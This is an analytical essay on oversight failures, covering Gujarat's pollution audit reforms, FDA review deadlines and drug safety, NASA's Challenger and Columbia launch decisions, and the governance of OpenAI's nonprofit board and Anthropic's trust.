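Pollution is unusually easy to re-measure. A second team can sample the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later, and any large, systematic gap between the two readings is suspicious. A back-check on a bank examiner's opinion of a bank's managers would produce only a second opinion. If examiners earned a bonus for agreeing with the checker, they might learn to predict the checker's opinion instead of judging the managers. Even in Gujarat, where the experiment lasted only two years, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

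The Gujarat board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court had created the audit system and had to agree to any change. The new rules took effect in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. But according to 3ie, the board had still not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019, and its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this.

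The board adopted the changes that reduce L but not the one that raises q. In the invented example, this is the second row of the table, where false reports are still profitable. The real numbers may be more favourable, but the experiment tested the full package, so it can't show that the partial version works.

The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on similar schemes but changed nothing. As of 2019, their rules required plants only to certify their own compliance. Neither state had an existing body of third-party auditors to reform.

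In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors and are meant to supplement inspections by existing regulators, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government-appointed agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. If the Gujarat experiment is a guide, the success of the rules will also depend heavily on whether the agency has pollution measured again to check the auditors' readings.

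## Drug reviewers working to a deadline

Since 1992, companies that apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug have helped pay for its reviews, much as the plants in Gujarat paid their auditors, although unlike the plants, they can't choose a different reviewer. The arrangement that introduced the fees also gave the FDA deadlines. If its decisions then got worse, the reviewers may have had too little time or a reason to please the industry.

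### Fees in exchange for speed

Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for deciding on a new drug. Its critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients with diseases such as AIDS wanted treatments sooner. The FDA says it had a backlog of overdue applications and needed more staff to clear it.

Congress passed the *Prescription Drug User Fee Act* in October 1992. According to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a summary by the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, the fees gained strong support only after agreement that the money would go entirely towards improving reviews and that the FDA would commit to specific review targets. The agency hired nearly 600 new reviewers.

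The FDA committed to deciding on 90 per cent of applications on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones, cut to 10 after Congress renewed the law in 1997. Either an approval or a rejection met the deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, and that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines. But if it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

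### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who helped define regulatory capture, studied the effect of the deadlines with Evan James Zucker, a medical student, and Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine. They published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used approval times going back to 1950 to check whether the deadlines had changed when the FDA approved drugs. They then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

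Approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in that period had 5.5 times the odds of other drugs of being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

FDA officials objected in the same journal that the data contained errors. Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction but stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) later analyzed the timing of approvals more fully, covering 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. The table shows how likely the FDA was, relative to a common baseline, to approve a standard drug in a given month if the drug was still under review.

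| Month of review | Before the deadlines | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, so the deadline very likely caused the peak. Priority drugs showed a similar peak at six months, when approval was about eight times as likely as in month four.

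Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They controlled for the disease, the year, whether the drug had priority, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease, and how many approvals the company already had. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5 per cent of other drugs received a new warning, for example, about 15 per cent of these drugs would. They also had more safety alerts.

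### How much of the finding holds up

The estimates are imprecise because few drugs receive warnings or are withdrawn. The standard errors in the 2012 paper imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Two of the officials who had objected in 2008 also disputed the new analysis. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argued that it still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After addressing both problems, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, summarises a later study by FDA officials of more than 200 drugs, in which closeness to the deadline did not predict warnings or withdrawals. The FDA has an interest in that result. The study also included only 30 drugs with new warnings and 11 withdrawals, so it could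 easily have missed a doubling of the risk.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues did find a link in their study of 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to the study's abstract, which katheride reproduced in a medical college library's post, *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Only three of the 123 events in the study were withdrawals, and the others were new boxed warnings or official safety notices.

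The bunching of approvals is therefore well established. Late approvals are probably linked to later warnings, though the increase in the odds may be closer to twofold than to the fourfold first reported. The large estimates for withdrawals depend on too few cases to be reliable.

The link may not be causal, either. Reviewers can approve straightforward drugs early, so those still waiting near the deadline may be the doubtful ones, which would have had more problems no matter when the FDA approved them. Downing and colleagues found less than half as many safety events among products reviewed in under 200 days. That finding fits this explanation and counts against the simple claim that faster reviews are more dangerous.

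Carpenter and colleagues tried to answer this objection by comparing the late approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. Doubtful drugs would have taken a long time then too, but reviewers had no deadline to meet. The results still pointed to an effect of the deadline. This is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because drugs and the methods for detecting their side effects have changed since then.

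### How a deadline can weaken honest review

A fixed deadline can cause mistakes even when the time allowed is enough on average. Suppose a team has 60 working days to review five applications, all due on the same date. Each takes 10 days to read and has a one-in-five chance of raising a doubt that takes another 10 days to settle. On average, a batch contains one doubtful application and needs 60 days, so the deadline looks reasonable. But 26 per cent of batches contain two or more, and the team then has time to settle only one. Over many batches, about a third of the doubtful applications never get the extra work.

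These reviewers care only about patients, and other reviewers in their place would run out of time just as often. With ten more days per batch, or enough extra staff to do ten more days' work, they would run out of time for about 6 per cent of doubtful applications instead of 33 per cent. Fees that pay for enough reviewers can therefore undo some of the harm that deadlines cause. The same reasoning applies to other fixed-length reviews, such as the 30-day window for US government access to new AI models.

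At the FDA, the work most at risk from deadlines is the label, which sets out a drug's warnings and who should not take it. Reviewers settle the label near the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by the health department's Inspector General, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The Inspector General said the deadlines encouraged the agency to "rush to finalize drug labels".

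The FDA may also have consulted outside advisers less. Carpenter and colleagues found that once the deadlines existed, it was less likely to send a drug to an advisory committee before approval. Drugs approved just before a deadline also seemed less likely than other drugs to have had such a review, but the difference was significant in only one of two analyses. Skipping the committee can mean losing a discussion of the drug's label. At each of 26 committee meetings on new drugs in 2008, the advisers discussed the label, and only two of those discussions were cursory.

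Rushed labels would explain why late approvals lead to more warnings, even if reviewers don't favour approval. The FDA might have been right to approve a drug but missed a risk and had to add the warning later.

The deadline is only partly a structural cause, however, because it has force only if missing it has consequences. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline, and that the resulting budget cut would be quick and certain. The damage from a bad approval is uncertain and slow to appear. In Downing and colleagues' study, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. If missing a deadline had no consequences for the FDA, its managers might let reviewers take longer over doubtful drugs, so the payoff test supports an incentive-based explanation of why the agency treats the date as fixed. But an individual reviewer may gain nothing by hurrying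 and still make mistakes for lack of time, which is a structural failure.

### Dependence on industry money

The rival explanation is that the fees changed what the FDA rewards. When the law passed, its opponents said it made the agency too dependent on drug companies for money. The law lasts five years at a time, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Congress's 2002 renewal, *Prescription Drug User Fees*, dedicates the fees to "expediting the drug development process".

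An agency in this position might promote managers for approving drugs quickly and treat a reviewer who keeps raising doubts as a problem. Staff would then pursue speed at the expense of work that is harder to measure, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

Supporters of this view can point to a study of 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, described by PNHP, a group of American doctors who favour public health insurance. After up to 16 years, 26.7% of drugs approved under the fee law had received a new black-box warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. But fees and deadlines arrived together, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Better detection of side effects could also have raised the later figure. Even Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen that shares the worry about faster approvals,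 accepts that the study could not show the funding caused the harm.

Carpenter and colleagues' comparison is more useful because every drug in their safety analysis came after the fee law. If the fees made reviewers generally eager to please companies, drugs approved in month five should have had as many safety problems as drugs approved in month ten. The fees may still have made the deadlines harder to ignore, but the FDA could protect its fee income by rejecting a doubtful drug on time.

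Carpenter and colleagues also checked whether companies with more previous approvals, which might have closer ties to the agency, had more safety problems. Each previous approval raised the odds of a new warning by about 3 per cent, but this was only marginally significant, and there was no clear link with withdrawals or alerts. The deadline effect remained after they controlled for previous approvals.

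### Approvals in December

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found surges in approvals that neither the fee law nor its deadlines can easily explain. In the US, 15 per cent of approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with the 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The December share was 21 per cent across the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the US but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the US or Europe.

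Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported side effects in both the US and the EU. With full controls, the American estimate for December was only marginally significant, but the one for the last ten days of the month was stronger. In years when December accounted for an unusually large share of approvals, the drugs approved that month had even more reported side effects.

The FDA depends on industry fees as much in November as in December, so the fees can't explain this pattern. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that December's drugs were more novel or that companies timed risky applications to fall due then. They conclude that officials were trying to finish pending work before a break. Their findings support the idea that haste causes mistakes, although they don't show that the 1992 deadlines caused any.

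Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and EU. The figure is very rough because it relies on reports of suspected side effects, which do not prove that a drug caused a death. It also leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Earlier access is also a benefit of the FDA's formal deadlines, which Carpenter and colleagues accept may have done more good than harm overall.

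Officials can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it, so haste alone doesn't explain why they approve drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators get credit for the number of drugs they approve, while nobody can see the harm that a rejection prevented. The FDA often cites its approvals when it asks Congress for its annual budget. Replacing the industry's fees with tax money might therefore leave much of the reward for approving drugs in place.

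Time pressure explains the pattern of late approvals better than dependence on fees does. But these studies of timing compare one month with another, so they would have missed the effect of fees if fees had lowered the FDA's standards by the same amount all year round. A government could test for that effect by paying for reviews from taxes while keeping the deadlines, or test the effect of deadlines by relaxing them while keeping the fees.

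The US seems unlikely to try either soon. The current fee law expires in September 2027, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page. BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that the proposed renewal keeps the existing review timelines. The renewal would also fund outside assessments of why applications succeed or fail on their first review.

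## NASA's launch decisions before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed on an unusually cold morning, and the night before, engineers had warned against launching. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and concluded that managers and engineers at NASA, the American space agency, had followed its rules while gradually coming to see a dangerous fault as normal. Many people had concluded instead that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to launch on time, because schedule pressure was the obvious explanation, as it was for the FDA's late approvals.

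The oversight body in this case was part of NASA. Before each flight, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified in writing that they were ready. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, then reviewed them, followed by the shuttle programme's managers in Houston and finally NASA headquarters. This process was called the Flight Readiness Review. NASA also had separate safety offices.

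### How the damage became acceptable

Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. The table draws on the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
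|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing, which loosened the seal | Thiokol judged the problem minor, though some Marshall engineers wanted a redesign |
| November 1981 | On the second shuttle flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into an O-ring | They kept flying and did not mention it at the next top-level review |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not work once the joint opened | NASA stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
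| February 1984 | Gas damaged O-rings in two joints | They calculated how much damage was possible and accepted it |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far (53°F, or 12°C), gas got past the first ring in several joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas damaged the second | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |

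The 1984 calculation set a permitted limit for what had been an unexpected fault. Engineers estimated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The margin was only about 5 per cent, although later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

In April 1985 the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the first ring would seal, but it did not. Engineers concluded that a leak test before the flight had missed a faulty seal, so they raised the test pressure, and flights continued. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that once the calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other kind too.

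The stronger leak test blew holes in the putty, and during launch these holes focused hot gas on the O-rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments. After the test pressure for those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights had such damage. NASA and Morton Thiokol both knew about the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that each seal had passed its test.

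Senior managers learned little of this. Marshall reviewed the January 1985 damage using an 18-page analysis, which warned that cold made leaks more likely. By the time the matter reached headquarters, it had been reduced to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The O-rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. In the engineers' tests, a squeezed O-ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F as the gap opened, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

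NASA's managers replied that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the deciding factor. The participants were comparing only flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern, but including the undamaged flights would have revealed one. According to the commission, O-rings had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.3 per cent. The data were available that night, although the right comparison is easier to choose after an accident.

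Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, though he added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two of their engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. When NASA asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. The officials with final authority never heard about the dispute.

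### Reckless managers or normal practice

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a commission member, compared the repeated decisions to fly with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

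The popular explanation was that managers knew the danger and launched anyway because of schedule pressure. It would be incentive-based if most managers would have given in to the same pressure, and a bad-actor explanation if these managers were unusually reckless.

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she began with that version and abandoned it. She had been looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the commission's report seemed to offer one. For her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she drew on an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and also interviewed the main participants herself. Several apparent signs of misconduct looked different in context:

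- Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan found them on charts for other shuttle parts too. A NASA procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable.
- Commission members took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review.
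- Boisjoly had warned in a 1985 memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". But "catastrophe" was also a formal category in NASA's system for ranking failures, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same ranking as the boosters. Vaughan argues that routine use had weakened the word.

Vaughan also found that the same sequence of decisions followed many flights. Engineers found damage to the boosters, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and redefined it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared many of the analyses that justified earlier launches. Both managers and engineers had accepted the boosters as safe enough to fly.

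Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people in an organisation gradually come to treat departures from expected performance as normal. Each departure they accept becomes the standard for judging the next, so they may take on a large risk without ever deciding to. Insiders see only a small step from the previous flight, so they don't notice how far the standard has moved, as an outsider looking at the whole series would.

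Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped the process. The first is that NASA had promised frequent, economical flights to an administration and Congress that had cut its budget, so compromises between cost, schedule and safety seemed like ordinary engineering. One booster manager told her he spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-rings, because losing a booster at sea was expensive and erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". The second, which she calls structural secrecy, is that the organisation's layers hid how serious the problem was. Reviews began with thick files and day-long arguments, but by the top level they had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Safety staff relied on the engineers they were checking to tell them which problems were serious.

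The loss of information and the reliance on precedent are structural causes. The budget pressure is closer to an incentive, because NASA expected its funding to depend on how often the shuttle flew. Vaughan's explanation therefore includes both kinds of cause, though she rejects the idea that managers consciously risked lives to keep to the schedule.

### What 24 successful flights could show

Mulloy told the commission that Thiokol had been proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. A record like that seems reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each flight had a 4 per cent chance of ending in disaster and that the flights were independent. The chance of 24 successes in a row would be

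$$0.96^{24} \approx 0.375$$

or about 37.5 per cent. A very dangerous shuttle would therefore have produced NASA's perfect record more than a third of the time.

| Assumed chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.6% |
| 1% | 78.6% |
| 4% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 8.0% |

The record does favour the safer figures, but not by much. Suppose a manager began by thinking it equally likely that the risk was 0.1 per cent or 4 per cent. After 24 successes, the manager should still give the higher figure a 28 per cent chance of being right. The average risk for the next flight would be about 1.2 per cent, twelve times the lower figure. If the risk were 4 per cent, the chance of an unbroken run of successes would fall below 5 per cent, the usual statistical threshold for rejecting that figure, only after 74 flights.

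Even this calculation is too generous to NASA, because it treats every safe return as equally successful. A flight that came back with a burnt O-ring was evidence both that the crew was safe that day and that the joint did not work as designed. In its reviews, NASA tended to give more weight to the safe return. Robert Hotz, a commission member, suggested to Mulloy that NASA had raised the amount of damage it would accept as the damage increased, and Mulloy agreed.

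No earlier shuttle flight had launched with a booster joint colder than 53°F, and the commission put Challenger's at 31°F. Successful launches in warmer weather, however many, would not have shown that the seal worked near freezing.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is too strong. The commission found that NASA's own problem-reporting requirements obliged Marshall to tell the programme's managers in Houston about launch constraints, and that those managers apparently never learned of the one on the O-rings. Marshall's staff may have used waivers properly and still broken the reporting rule. By January 1986 the tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it. Thiokol had asked for the closure, and when the commission asked a Thiokol engineer why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy called the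 entry an error.

One of her corrections to the commission is also less decisive than it looks. She objects that the commission described a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling the joint's design unacceptable, when Ray had written that "no change" was unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the joint's history also quotes those words correctly, and it identifies Ray as the real author of a 1979 memo that called Thiokol's view that the design was adequate "completely unacceptable". Some engineers had plainly objected to the design, even if they later accepted the risk of flying with it.

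Boisjoly's objection was more personal. After reading Vaughan's draft, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but he had testified that during the teleconference he felt they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Nobody could have proved this, since O-rings had been damaged before without a disaster.

Lund's testimony supports him. Lund said Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, and that he realised only days later that the roles had switched. But Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to his thinking. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other flights.

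Thiokol also had a financial reason to please Marshall. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if the company did not solve the seal problem soon. Like the auditors in Gujarat, Thiokol was certifying safety to a client that could take its business elsewhere, although here the client was also the reviewer. This incentive does not prove that the contract changed the managers' minds. It could also have encouraged caution, because a disaster would endanger the contract far more than a delay would.

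Vaughan answers that schedule pressure alone can't explain the decision, because NASA often delayed flights. It had postponed Challenger's launch three times, and the booster engineers who opposed the launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay for another flight. She adds that, of the working engineers on the call, the commission heard only from the seven who opposed the launch. Most participants accepted her reconstruction, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be from people with no stake in the matter, because her account is kinder than the commission's to those who approved the launch.

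The two accounts are more compatible than their proponents suggest. Normalization explains why nobody grounded the shuttle between 1981 and 1985, and why Marshall's managers saw a 53°F limit as a sudden demand with little data behind it. It explains less well why Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers within half an hour. Customer pressure is a plausible reason for that decision.

### Columbia as a replacement test

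In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck its wing. The shuttle disintegrated as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. This was seventeen years after Challenger, so the accident provides a rough test of whether replacing the decision-makers changes the decisions. If unusually reckless people had caused the Challenger disaster, ordinary successors should have made different decisions.

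In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), Vaughan describes how similar the decisions were. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam to fall off the tank, but falling foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get satellite images of the wing, but managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. As with Challenger, worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

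The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that NASA had lost Challenger and Columbia partly "because of the failure of NASA's organizational system". In its chapter on the safety programme, the board found that people throughout the organisation had tolerated foam damage without enough engineering justification, and that safety staff had stayed silent.

The resemblance between the two sets of decisions is good evidence against a pure bad-actor explanation. It also supports Vaughan's 1996 prediction that replacing staff would not prevent another accident, because newcomers would face the same forces. The loss of a second shuttle is less informative, since even a 1 per cent risk per flight would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in a hundred flights.

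Several things weaken the comparison. Vaughan worked for the board and largely wrote its chapter comparing the accidents, so that chapter does not independently confirm her theory. There is also little evidence about how much of NASA's staff had been replaced between the accidents. Vaughan noted in 1996 that few top administrators from the time of Challenger remained, but engineers and middle managers may have stayed longer, and newcomers would have learned NASA's habits from them. Finally, worried engineers had written a series of memos about O-rings before Challenger, but there was no similar series about foam before Columbia.

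The Challenger and Columbia cases both come from flights that ended in disaster. NASA accepted faults in many other shuttle parts, and most of them never caused an accident. It also grounded the shuttle for some problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. To learn how often normalization leads to disaster, researchers would have to track all the faults NASA accepted and compare them with those it stopped to fix.

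The most important weakness of the comparison is that budget pressure continued along with the organisation's habits. After an initial increase in funding, NASA again faced cuts, reduced its safety staff and had to keep to a schedule for building the International Space Station. If pressure to launch caused both accidents, replacing the people would have helped no more than if habits had caused them. The comparison therefore counts against blaming individuals, but it can't separate the effects of NASA's procedures from those of its incentives. Testing the effect of incentives would require a period in which NASA's funding no longer depended on frequent flights, and there wasn't one.

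After 1986, NASA moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, improved its tracking of faults and gave astronauts a role in launch reviews. The commission had also called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. The safety staff at each centre still reported to the centre's director, and their funding came from the activities they were supposed to check. The loss of Columbia is therefore not evidence that the commission's design would have failed, because NASA never tried it.

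## OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic went much further than NASA did with its safety office and put a body with a public purpose above the business. This body is a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Both can choose company directors, which bank examiners and pollution auditors could never do. But a company also depends on its staff, its investors and the firms that supply its computing power, all of whom can make that authority very hard to use.

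### From a charity to a company with investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to make money for shareholders. But a charity can't sell shares, and training large models soon cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

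OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Most of the board's members had to be independent directors, who could not own a stake in the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board. But OpenAI's employees owned stakes in its profits, and in late 2023 they were about to sell some of these in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

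### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman and resigned. Microsoft then offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced Altman's return four days after the firing and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

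Formally, the board could remove Altman without anyone's consent. Its nonprofit controlled the company, investors had no vote on who ran it, and the three independent directors who voted against Altman had no shares to lose. But the staff stood to lose a great deal, because the buyers might have withdrawn from the share sale if Altman did not return. Investors could refuse to provide more money. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that his company could continue the work on its own.

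Microsoft's offer also made it much safer for employees to protest. An employee who quit alone would have lost a well-paid job and changed nothing. With jobs waiting for everyone, each signature made the next one less risky. The directors still had a legal right to refuse, but they might then have been left controlling a company with hardly any staff, while a competitor with the same technology employed the people who had left.

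### Blaming people and blaming the design

Two accounts of these events blame individuals: one blames Altman, and the other blames the directors who removed him. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misled it for years. She said, for instance, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the episode, found that the old board had acted within its authority but had moved too fast, without a full inquiry, warning to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

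A third account is that the design was at fault, because almost any directors would have lost once the staff and Microsoft opposed them. The replacement test partly supports this account. More experienced directors might have spoken to Microsoft first and published their reasons, and some employees might then have stayed. But these directors would still have put the share sale at risk, and Microsoft would still have wanted to hire the staff.

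The payoff test is more revealing. If the employees had not been about to sell their shares, and Microsoft had agreed not to hire them, far fewer would probably have signed the letter. Nobody knows how many signed to protect their money and how many signed because they were loyal to Altman or believed the board had treated him unfairly. Whichever side was at fault, personal conduct seems a good explanation of why the board removed Altman but a weaker one of why it had to take him back, because the pressure to reinstate him came mainly from what other people stood to lose.

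The episode is also limited as evidence about safety. WilmerHale concluded that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the board never tried to stop a dangerous model. If the directors were wrong to remove him, his return corrected a mistake. But the episode does show that a board with full legal control could not keep its most important decision in force for even a week.

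### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI later wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed one that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. The final version, in October 2025, removed the cap on investors' returns and had these main terms:

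- The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects.
- The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint or remove all of its directors.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
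- On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the company's mission, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power to halt a release is far more specific than any power the 2023 board had. According to Stokel-Walker, though, an internal group of OpenAI staff normally assesses a new model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether it is safe to release. To halt a release, the committee therefore has to overrule a decision the company's leaders have already made.

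Many people also sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the final terms better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thinks it's hard for directors with both roles "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

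Keeping the boards apart would not remove the Foundation's own financial interest. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion in October 2025. If halting a model cut the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on charity. A director who owned no shares and cared only about doing good might therefore still hesitate to halt the model.

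The restructuring changed the board's powers more than it changed the conditions that defeated the board in 2023, since employees still own shares and can still leave. The main new protection is that two state attorneys general can enforce the terms, but its strength depends on how firmly they and their successors want to do so. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a scholar who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was making it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

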